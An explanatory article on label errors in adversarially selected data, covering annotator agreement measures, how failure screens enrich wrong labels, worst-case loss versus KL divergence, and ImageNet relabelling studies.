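# How reliable human labels are on adversarially selected inputs

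## Labels, agreement and adversarial selection

Systems that sort images, filter messages or rank answers mostly learn to reproduce labels that people have given to examples. To make a system more robust, developers look for inputs it gets wrong, train it on those, and test it on more of the same kind. They count an answer as wrong when it differs from the human label. If people label these inputs less reliably than ordinary ones, some of the system's apparent failures are actually labelling errors.

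Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a passage makes a sentence definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) gives an example where people disagreed about the label. A Wikipedia passage says that Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian lawyer and politician, was the elder brother of a noted novelist. A crowdworker wrote a sentence saying, roughly, that Karanth had a brother who was a novelist and a politician. The crowdworker labelled it neutral, since the passage doesn't mention whether the brother was a politician, but the model chose entailment. Of the three other people who then labelled the pair, two chose neutral and one chose entailment. The crowdworker's label stood, and the item was recorded as a model error.

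That was probably the right decision, because the only politician in the passage is Karanth himself. But one of the three checkers gave the same answer as the model, and if a second had done so, the model's "error" would not have been recorded.

### From votes to a gold label

A label is the category that an annotator, who may be a crowdworker, a contractor or an expert, records for an input. The label against which developers score a model is usually called the gold label, and it can be chosen in several ways. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) took about a tenth of their data, including the parts meant for testing, and showed each sentence pair to four annotators besides the person who had written it. A category with at least three of the five votes, including the writer's, became the gold label, and if no category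 had three, they recorded a dash. In preference data, where annotators compare a model's answers, the major public datasets hold only one annotator's choice or a single consensus label, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

When a developer keeps only the winning category, a label that won by three votes to two looks the same as one that won by five to none.

Adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs selected because the model handles them badly, depends more on the gold label than ordinary training does. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the dataset that contains the Karanth item, and their procedure shows why. They gave a writer a passage and a target label, and asked for a sentence that made the target label correct but that the model would label differently. The writer had five attempts in the first round and ten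 in later rounds, and saw the model's probabilities after each attempt. When the model's answer differed from the target, two verifiers labelled the passage and sentence, and a third broke any tie. Pairs on which the writer and the verifiers still disagreed were discarded. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected pairs together with older data, and the writers began again on the stronger model.

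In this loop, the label establishes that a failure happened and determines what the model learns from it. Standard classifier training adjusts the model to lower −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label *y* for the input *x*. This moves the model towards *y* even if *y* is wrong. A single wrong label therefore produces a false failure and then trains the model towards the wrong answer.

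### Three kinds of hard input

Some inputs have a clear answer that is difficult to find. One passage in the same dataset describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name. The crowdworker wrote "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" and labelled it entailment, and both verifiers agreed. The sentence is true because the crowdworker was writing in 2019, when the 1978 film was 41 years old and the remake was 15. The model predicted contradiction, and a hurried person might well do the same, since a single film can't have two ages.

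Other inputs are contested, meaning that careful annotators who follow the same definition still disagree about them. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new votes on each of a set of pairs whose gold label had been decided by three votes to two. In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The new votes split evenly, with 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the split, because the annotators had to pass a test before they started and answer check questions as they worked. Some readers take a parachute descent to be a fall to safety and others want the premise to say so, so more votes of the same kind would only measure the split more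 precisely.

Other inputs have label errors, which are recorded labels that careful review under the task's own definition would overturn. In another pair from the same collection, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the sentence claims that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, so entailment became the gold label. Of the 100 later votes, 93 were for neutral, which is right under the task's definition because she might be hearing a podcast, or nothing.

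Whether a label is wrong can depend on "the task's own definition". Williams and colleagues had a linguist with a decade's experience go through the development data of *Adversarial NLI* and mark labels that looked wrong. One was the label neutral for "limbo is a type of dance", paired with instructions for playing limbo with a broom or a long pole. That label is an error if annotators may use common knowledge, but defensible if they must stick to the text. The linguist also tagged as ambiguous a sentence claiming that a 2012 television film is seven years old "this year", since the answer depends on the date. By that standard, the *Toolbox Murders* item is clear only to someone who knows that the item dates from 2019, and anyone labelling it today ought to reject it.

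In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate error from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. They define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, and valid variation as differing labels that each have a sound reason. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

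One of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' items shows that whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. The passage gives the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the sentence gives it as up to $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the passage gives cents, not dollars, but later rejected that reasoning. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is therefore an error if the annotator who gave it decides, but valid if a majority of the other annotators decides. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let the original annotator decide, which they describe as the strict option.

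*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whole labelling tasks rather than single inputs. It tests whether a task behaves as if there were one shared truth behind it, or as if annotators differed in structured ways. If they do, looking for "the correct label" may not make sense.

A model's failure does not show which of these cases an input belongs to, because we observe only a mismatch between the model's answer and the recorded label. On the *Toolbox Murders* pair, the mismatch comes from a model that missed a trick. A model can produce the same mismatch on the parachute pair by taking the other reasonable reading, and it does so on the headphones pair by being right. Guo (2026) makes this argument about image benchmarks in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and points out that trying again does not help, since a wrong label counts against a model every time. A perfect model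 would fail on the mislabelled inputs and on none of the clear ones. Selecting for failure can therefore raise the share of wrong labels above its level in the whole pool, which Guo calls error enrichment.

Determining which case it is requires someone to examine the input again. This can be done through verification, in which other annotators check whether a claimed model failure is real, or adjudication, in which a more trusted or better informed judge settles a disagreement between annotators.

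### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

Researchers seldom have the true answers, so they measure how consistently annotators label and hope that consistency indicates accuracy. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of inputs on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers can use the share of pairs of labels that agree. Percentage agreement can be misleadingly high because annotators sometimes agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of the inputs belong to one category and 5% to another. Two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions, without reading the inputs, would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so two real annotators with 90% agreement would be doing worse than chance.

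Cohen's kappa subtracts the free part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each category. Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which two veterinary eye specialists looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding.

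| | Examiner 2: fit | Examiner 2: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: fit | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: unfit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The two examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 eyes, or 88%. Chance agreement is (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60), or about 86%, so kappa is only about 0.18. At least one examiner called the eye unfit in eight cases, and they agreed on one of the eight. Annotators who look for rare harmful messages in a stream of harmless ones have the same problem. Their overall agreement comes mostly from the easy, harmless messages, and the harmful ones barely affect it.

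Kappa also depends on the mix of categories. Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the table so that the examiners still agreed on 53 eyes, but now rated 27 of them fit and 26 unfit. Kappa rose to 0.77, although the number of disagreements had not changed. This complicates comparisons between ordinary and adversarially selected inputs, because selection often changes the mix. (The test sets of *Adversarial NLI*, for instance, contain equal numbers of the three labels by design.) A difference in kappa between the two sets may be due largely to the mix rather than to the annotators, so it helps to report percentage agreement and the category counts alongside kappa.

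Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures accuracy. Suppose two annotators sort 100 inputs into two categories and each gets 20 wrong. If they get the same 20 wrong, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1, but if their errors don't overlap, they agree on only 60. Each annotator is 80% accurate in both cases. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses of an event, who may share a prejudice and be wrong together. Shared errors are a greater concern when someone has designed the inputs around a tempting wrong answer, because all the annotators are drawn towards the same mistake.

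Low agreement doesn't prove bad work either, as the parachute shows. Nie, Zhou and Bansal therefore judged their annotators with known-answer controls, which are inputs with an established label mixed in among the real ones, rather than by agreement. But the established label also came from a vote, in which more than 95% of 50 annotators had to agree, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes would have counted as correct.

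### How inputs get selected

A failure screen starts from a pool of inputs that already have labels. The builder runs one or more models over the pool and keeps only the inputs, called survivors, on which the models disagree with the recorded label. Guo describes two such screens for photographs. The builders of ImageNet-A kept images that two classifiers got wrong under ten different crops, and the builders of ImageNet-Hard kept images that a single model got wrong under all 324 zoomed crops. A builder can tighten a screen by requiring failure from more models or on more attempts. Nobody rechecks the labels unless the builder adds a step for it.

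In adversarial data collection, people write new inputs to fool a model, as the writers for *Adversarial NLI* did. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which presents a web platform for this work, states the aim as an input that the model will misclassify and another person will not. A writer paid for fooling the model can do so with a clever sentence or a doubtful label, and it takes another person to notice the difference. Nie and colleagues therefore paid their bonus only for failures that verifiers had confirmed.

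In red teaming, testers attack a model to find requests that draw out harmful or forbidden behaviour, and they may use other models to write the attacks. Annotators usually label the model's response, judging whether it broke the rules and how badly. They judge it against a written policy, which may have been drafted without such a case in mind. Developers can then train the model, or a separate safety classifier, on the attacks that annotators counted as successful.

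Optimisation against a judge selects outputs that the judge rates highly, rather than inputs that the model gets wrong. A developer has people rate a model's outputs, or trains a second model to imitate their ratings, and then adjusts the first model to score as high as possible. A simpler version is to generate many answers to one question and keep the one that the judge likes best. Both methods favour good answers, but also bad answers that the judge mistakes for good ones, so they can find and exploit the annotators' mistakes even if no one intends it.

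## Why selecting a model's mistakes collects wrong labels

The effect is easiest to calculate for a task with two possible answers, yes and no. Suppose annotators mislabel a fraction *n* of the inputs and the model gives the wrong answer on a fraction *e*. Suppose also that these mistakes are independent, so the model errs as often on mislabelled inputs as on correctly labelled ones.

The model and the label then differ in two situations. Either the label is wrong and the model is right, which happens on a fraction *n*(1 − *e*) of the inputs, or the model is wrong and the label is right, which happens on a fraction *e*(1 − *n*). If both are right they agree, and if both are wrong they also agree, because a yes/no task has only one wrong answer. The share of disagreements that come from a wrong label is therefore

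share = *n*(1 − *e*) / [*n*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *n*)]

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives an example in which language models disagreed with a label that was wrong. The task was to judge whether a passage describing Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 supports the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016." The recorded label was "no", but the models gave "yes" a probability of 0.98, and experts who reviewed the example chose "yes".

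A dataset of 100,000 inputs with a label error rate of 1% has 1,000 wrong labels. The table shows how three models of different quality would handle them.

| Model error rate | Label wrong, model right | Model wrong, label right | All disagreements | Share from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 1,980 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99 | 1,098 | 91% |

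Across the rows, the number of real failures falls a hundredfold, while the number of false failures rises slightly because a better model gets more of the wrongly labelled inputs right. A better model's apparent failures are therefore more likely to be false, and once the model errs less often than the annotators do, most of them are. Someone who collected the bottom-row model's failures to train its successor would collect mostly wrong labels.

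Real classifiers show the same trend. Among the 66 that Guo ran on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the share of wrong labels among a model's mistakes rose from 18% for the old network AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate one. The effect is small when a model is much less accurate than its labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an independent language model disagreed with 37 of 1,065 labels (3.5%), and those labels accounted for only 11% of the tested model's mistakes. On the other 89%, both labellers agreed and the tested model was wrong.

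### Failures rarer than label errors

Adding the two situations together gives the rate *d* at which the model and the labels disagree:

*d* = *n* + *e*(1 − 2*n*)

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves this formula and draws two consequences from it. First, a perfect model still disagrees with the labels at the rate *n*. Second, the labels still rank models in the right order on average, because the factor (1 − 2*n*) is the same for every model. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can therefore tolerate some wrong labels if there are enough labels in total.

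Measuring a failure rate far below the label error rate is much harder. Rearranging the formula gives *e* = (*d* − *n*) / (1 − 2*n*), so a developer who knows *n* exactly can recover *e*. Take the model that errs on 0.1% of inputs and disagrees with the labels on 1.098%. The true label error rate is 1%, but a developer who believes it is 1.1% will calculate a model error rate slightly below zero. A developer who believes it is 0.9% will calculate 0.2%, twice the model's true error rate. To estimate *n* to within a tenth of a percentage point with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to recheck about 38,000 randomly chosen inputs without making any mistakes themselves, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the model's failure rate.

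Rechecking only the disagreements takes less work. In the example there are 1,098, including 99 of the model's 100 real mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did something similar with samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In four of the benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of flawed questions was larger than the error rate that developers reported for their best models. On most of the fifteen, more than half of the models' failures came from flaws in the benchmark.

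Real failures remained after Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the flawed questions, though many developers had concluded that the remaining errors were all noise. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models tested in early 2025 misidentified what "it" refers to. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. These weaknesses are systematic, but they couldn't be distinguished in the original scores from errors on flawed questions.

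Vendrow and colleagues point out that with this method, nobody inspects a question if its answer key is wrong and every model gives the same wrong answer. Their counts of flawed questions are therefore lower bounds.

### An identity that holds for any screen

The disagreement formula assumes a yes/no task, one model and independent mistakes. Guo uses an identity that needs none of these assumptions:

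θ = π*c* / *f*

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled inputs that survive the screen, *f* is the share of all inputs that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. The identity follows from counting. In a pool of *N* inputs, π*N* have wrong labels and *c*π*N* of those survive, so dividing by the *fN* total survivors gives θ. In the yes/no example, π is *n*, *c* is 1 − *e* and *f* is the disagreement rate, so for the best model in the table, θ is 1% × 99.9% / 1.098%, or 91% again.

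A screen enriches errors by the factor *c*/*f*, where *c* is the rate at which it lets through wrongly labelled inputs and *f* is the rate for correctly labelled ones. If the two rates were equal, the screen wouldn't enrich errors at all, however strict it was. Asking more models, or asking the same model again, removes many correctly labelled inputs because one of the answers may be right. It removes fewer wrongly labelled inputs because a model would have to give the same wrong answer as the annotator. As a screen gets stricter, *f* therefore tends to fall faster than *c*.

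Since *c* can't exceed 1, the identity also implies that θ can't exceed π/*f*. If 1% of the labels in a pool are wrong, a screen that keeps 20% of the pool will have at most 5% wrong labels. If it keeps only 1% of the pool, the limit is 100%, so every example it keeps could in principle be mislabeled.

People who look for label errors use the same effect deliberately. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built an indicator from the answers of 114 models, using a statistical theory that testers developed to compare exam questions by who gets them right. Of the benchmark items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The 81% combines label errors with subjective items, which are closer to contested inputs. Even so, a benchmark builder who kept the flagged items because they seemed hard would have kept mostly mislabelled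 or subjective ones.

### When the model shares the annotators' mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, and it was far from true in one of Guo's screens, which used a single classifier, ResNet-50, on a pool with 11.1% wrong labels. The screen let 23.5% of the images through, and 27.6% of those had a wrong label, so the identity gives a *c* of about 0.58. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the annotators' would almost never pick the same wrong category as they did. Its *c* would be close to 1, and about 47% of the survivors would have wrong labels. ResNet-50 instead gave the recorded wrong answer on roughly 42% of the wrongly labelled images. Other single classifiers behaved similarly, with a median *c* of 0.53 on ImageNet and 0.47 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories.

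One explanation is that the model has learned the annotators' habits from its training labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found evidence for this when they scored 34 models on only the ImageNet images whose labels human reviewers had replaced. The large network NASNet ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is unavoidable, since an answer that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one, but that doesn't explain why the larger, generally more accurate networks matched the wrong labels more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that smaller networks may be worse at learning the pattern of errors, and that designers may have tuned newer networks to score well on the flawed test.

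*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's test images. Under the new labels, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for three general-purpose language models that accept images and had not learned from ImageNet's labels. It rose by between 0.05 and 1.2 points for models trained on the original labels. Part of the gain comes from labels that were incomplete rather than wrong, because the new labels accept any of the objects a person notices in a photograph. Still, the comparison suggests that a model's apparent mistakes include more correct answers when the model was not trained on the dataset's labels.

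To include shared mistakes in the formula, let *j* be the fraction of inputs on which the label and the model are both wrong. Wrong labels then cause disagreements on a fraction *n* − *j* of inputs and model errors on a fraction *e* − *j*, so the share of disagreements caused by wrong labels is (*n* − *j*) / (*n* + *e* − 2*j*). Raising *j* moves this share away from one half, which makes a weak model's apparent failures more likely to be real and a strong model's less likely. With 1% wrong labels and a model that errs on 10% of inputs, the share falls from 8% to 5% if half of the wrong labels coincide with model errors. With a model that errs on 0.1%, the share rises from 91% to 95% if half of the model's errors coincide with wrong labels.

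Wrong labels also hide failures. Suppose that a model copies half of the 1,000 wrong labels in a pool of 100,000 and errs on 0.1% of the correctly labelled inputs. It makes 599 real mistakes, 500 copied and 99 of its own. Scoring the model against the labels also gives 599 failures, but these are the 99 real ones plus 500 inputs on which the model was right. The measured error rate is correct, but about five-sixths of the inputs counted as failures are not failures, and training on their labels would teach the model the annotators' mistakes that it had not already copied. In a more extreme case, *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) put the same labelling errors into the training and validation data and found that models appeared to perform well with up to a quarter of the labels wrong.

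### Hard inputs and the edges of a definition

The other explanation for shared mistakes is that some inputs mislead people and models alike. So far, every input has had the same chance of a wrong label, but under input-dependent noise the chance varies from input to input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who misread a blurry X-ray more often than a sharp one, and contrasts it with annotators who call wolves huskies at about the same rate in every photograph, where the noise depends only on the category. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) adds the annotator's expertise, since experts should make fewer mistakes on the same image.

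Real label errors seem to depend on the input. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test on Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing pictures, that rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent of the input. Errors also tend to occur on inputs that are hard to classify. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), annotators of biological datasets often confuse very similar categories. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) models the extreme case for two categories, in which the chance of a labelling error approaches one half, the same as random guessing, as an input nears the boundary between them.

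When annotators mislabel hard inputs more often than easy ones, selecting hard inputs raises the label error rate, even if they aren't selected because a model disagreed with their labels. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard, and annotators mislabel 10% of those and none of the others. The overall label error rate is 1%, but anyone who picks out the hard tenth, with or without a model, gets a set in which 10% of the labels are wrong.

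If annotators err on 1% of inputs regardless of difficulty, relabelling each of the 1,098 disagreements in the earlier example once would leave only about 11 wrong labels. But on the hard tenth, a new label is as likely to be wrong as the first, so relabelling by the same kind of annotator achieves little.

Input-dependent noise also undermines the result about rankings. If annotators mislabel an input with probability *n*(*x*), a model error on that input raises the expected number of disagreements with the labels by 1 − 2*n*(*x*). An error therefore adds 1 expected disagreement on an input that annotators always label correctly, but only 0.2 on an input that they mislabel 40% of the time. If two models make the same number of real errors, the one whose errors fall on inputs that annotators mislabel more often will look better.

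People trying to fool a model have a further reason to submit borderline cases. Suppose a model must not describe injuries, and a writer earns a bonus for each violation that a safety classifier misses. The writer can look for a clear injury that the classifier fails to recognise, or can describe a bruise, a fainting fit or a dented robot and insist that it counts. Clear cases are easy to find against a weak classifier. They become rare as developers train the classifier on them, but doubtful cases don't, because no amount of training can make a classifier match labels that annotators wouldn't reliably repeat. Even honest writers therefore have a growing incentive to argue about what counts as an injury.

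Verification stops only some of these inputs. If annotators split evenly between two labels on an input and the writer picks the one the model didn't, the first two verifiers in the *Adversarial NLI* procedure would both agree with the writer a quarter of the time. They would split half of the time, and a third verifier would then agree with the writer in half of those cases. The input would therefore pass as a confirmed model error half of the time.

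### Worst-case loss and label entropy

*Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) shows that a search for a model's failures tends to select inputs that annotators disagree about, even when the model is perfect. The probability that an annotator gives input *x* the label *y* is *p*(*y* | *x*), and the probability that the model assigns to that label is *q*(*y* | *x*). Ordinary training lowers the loss −log *q*(*y* | *x*), averaged over inputs *x* from a fixed distribution *D* and labels *y* from *p*.

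Robust training prepares for the worst distribution instead of the usual one. An adversary chooses *D* to make the loss as large as possible, and the developer chooses the model that does best against that adversary:

minimise over *q*, maximise over *D*: the average of −log *q*(*y* | *x*)

An adversary that may choose any distribution can put all the weight on the inputs with the highest loss. Li and Michael consider a model that already matches the annotators exactly, so that *q* equals *p*. The loss on an input is then the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the entropy of its labels. Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when all annotators choose the same label and 1 when they split evenly between two. The adversary therefore picks the inputs on which annotators disagree most, although the model has nothing left to learn from them.

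Their remedy is to subtract the entropy from the loss:

minimise over *q*, maximise over *D*: the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

The subtraction leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the model's distribution matches the annotators' and positive otherwise.

| Input | Annotators' split | Model's probability for the first label | Loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
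|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, model unsure | 100–0 | 60% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Contested, model matches annotators | 50–50 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Contested, model overconfident | 50–50 | 99% | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Most annotators wrong, model right | 90–10 | 1% | 5.98 | 0.47 | 5.51 |

An adversary who selects inputs by their loss prefers the contested input in the second row to the clear one in the first, although only the clear one exposes a weakness in the model. The subtraction reverses this order.

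Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, find the same problem in a setting without annotators. One source always produces the number 0.1, while another produces 0 or 1 at random. A developer must predict both with a single guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. The random source gives the higher loss for both guesses, 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6, a poor guess for the only predictable source. If the developer instead compares each guess with the better of the two on each source, the loss from 0.3 is at most 0.03 higher and the loss from 0.6 is up to 0.21 higher, so this rule selects 0.3.

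They also give a case in which the subtraction does worse. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two sources, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second is plainly the better compromise. But a third model, useless on the second source, has no loss on the first, and measured against that zero loss, the second model falls short by slightly more than the first model does. How well the subtraction works therefore depends on the baseline. Li and Michael's baseline avoids this particular problem, because a model that matched the annotators everywhere would reach it on every input at once.

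In practice, nobody knows *p*(*y* | *x*) without collecting many labels per input. Li and Michael regard verification as a rough substitute, since discarding inputs on which verifiers disagree removes much of the entropy. But this filtering can also discard the third row of the table along with the second, and in the third row the model has a real fault because it is almost certain where people are evenly divided. Li and Michael went on to test whether models trained on data filtered this way become overconfident.

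Another substitute uses a second model to estimate the unpredictable part of the loss. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021), a workshop paper, shows why this is needed. It gave 10% of the training images random labels and found that the images with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled. The full version, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022), trains a small model on separate data and subtracts its loss from the main model's. Neither model can predict a random label, so the two losses largely cancel and the input ranks lower for selection.

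None of these subtractions removes a mistake that most annotators share. In the last row of the table, nine annotators in ten choose the wrong label, the model is almost certain of the right one, and the KL divergence is the highest in the table. A second model trained on the same annotators' labels would learn the mistake too and fail to cancel it. Li and Michael exclude this case by assuming that all annotators follow one probabilistic rule and that the goal is to match that rule. They note that when a task is meant to have a single right answer, a model's behaviour on arguable inputs may matter little for evaluation, though finding those inputs can still help developers define the task more precisely.

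## What relabelling shows when models screen existing data

Counting the label errors that a failure screen collects requires a pool in which people have rechecked every label. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images qualify because two groups have independently relabelled all of them. Guo ran hundreds of screens on these images, using 103 public classifiers as filters, and counted how many of the selected images had a wrong label.

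### Two relabellings of the same images

An original ImageNet label names one of 1,000 classes and typically reflects the search query that retrieved the image. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to produce better labels. The annotators first wrote a definition of each class, then worked through groups of related classes and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. They could accept or ignore suggestions from models. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to anyone but an expert. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

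The older relabelling, ReaL, comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Its raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed.

Guo uses the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues as the main reference. An original label counts as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects, or if the image contains no ImageNet class. After Guo set aside the 2% of images the annotators were unsure about, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 15.7% under ReaL. Another 30% of the images show several labelled objects. Guo counts their labels as correct, although a model that names one of the other objects is still marked wrong.

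The two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the images. The label is wrong according to both for 3,008 images, according to only Volkov and colleagues for 2,402, and according to only ReaL for 4,448. They thus agree on fewer than a third of the images that either marks as wrong, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.39. They differ partly because ReaL's raters rejected every proposed class for 6% of the images. Other estimates of the error rate are even further apart. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 6% of the images, but they rechecked only those that an automatic method had flagged, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20%. Nobody knows ImageNet's error rate to within a few points, so comparing the survivors with the whole pool under one relabelling is more informative than either figure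 alone.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Guo built the main screens from 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. The screen that requires all 66 to fail against those labels selects 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set. The annotators reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and found that 61% have a wrong label (69% under ReaL). A further 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11%, or 204 images, are correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model recognises anything, as the builder of a hard benchmark would want. For 71% of the selected images, at least one model names a class that the annotators found in the image.

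For these figures, the identity θ = π*c*/*f* gives survival rates of about 21% for the wrongly labelled images and 1.6% for the correctly labelled ones. The other 79% of the wrongly labelled images dropped out because at least one model gave the same wrong answer as the label.

In a follow-up, Guo compared this screen with a common way of finding label errors: ranking images by the average probability that the classifiers give to the recorded label, then inspecting the lowest. When both methods selected the same number of images, 61% of the screen's selections and 58% of the ranking's had wrong labels, and the two selections had 77% of their images in common.

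The reference labels may be least reliable on these images. Volkov and colleagues cite an earlier case study on difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators. In about half the cases, the annotators admitted they had been wrong or added the model's answer to their own. The annotators may also have relied too much on the models, since they saw model suggestions while they worked. That would make the 61% too high. ReaL is not an independent check on this because its raters also chose among classes that models had proposed.

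### How the share grows as a screen gets stricter

Guo made screens stricter either by adding models or by showing one model several random crops of each image. The share of wrong labels rises along roughly the same curve either way. The curve is a power law, *c* = *A* × *f*^β, and substituting it into the identity gives

θ = π × *A* × *f*^(β − 1)

θ would stay constant if β were 1, because wrongly and correctly labelled images would drop out at the same rate, and it would double with each halving of the survivors if β were 0, because the same number of wrong labels would survive every screen. The fitted β is about 0.58 when models are added and 0.43 when crops are added, so each halving multiplies θ by 1.34 or 1.49, respectively. Under the fit for added models, about 32% of the surviving labels are wrong when a screen keeps 20% of ImageNet, and about 57% are wrong when it keeps 5%. Under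 ReaL, θ grows more slowly, by factors of 1.19 and 1.30 per halving, but starts from a higher error rate.

Zooming is less selective. When Guo used ImageNet-Hard's zoomed crops instead, θ rose by a factor of only 1.24 per halving. Among images whose recorded label the classifier ResNet-50 doesn't predict at normal size, at least one crop produced that label for 90% of the correctly labelled images. The same happened for 78% of the wrongly labelled ones, presumably because a crop sometimes shows an object that resembles the wrong class.

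Guo tested whether the curve, fitted to 66 models, also held for two other families: 22 models that match images to text and 14 models pretrained on very large collections. Over almost 400 screens, the predicted and measured shares of wrong labels differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in each family. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters little, but these tests used the same images as the original fit. Guo then replayed the screening rules of three published benchmarks on ImageNet's images, and ran new screens on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images that other researchers collected using ImageNet's original procedure.

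| Pool | Rule for keeping an image | Wrong labels in pool | Images kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Four models fail (ImageNet-D's rule) | 11.1% | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet | One model fails on 324 crops (ImageNet-Hard's rule) | 11.1% | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | ResNet-50 fails | 11.9% | 36.8% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | At least 50 of 66 models fail | 11.9% | 20.6% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
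| ImageNet-V2 | All 66 models fail | 11.9% | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-50 fails on ten crops (ImageNet-A's rule) | 6.5% | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |

On ImageNet-V2, 67% of the labels selected by the strictest screen were wrong, far more than the 46% the curve predicts. Both figures are based on a separate human relabelling of that set. When Guo used two AI models as judges instead, the share was 53%, slightly below the 58% predicted by the matching version of the curve. The models found only 57% of the errors found in the human relabelling, so the human figure is probably closer to the truth, but the size of the gap clearly depends on who relabels.

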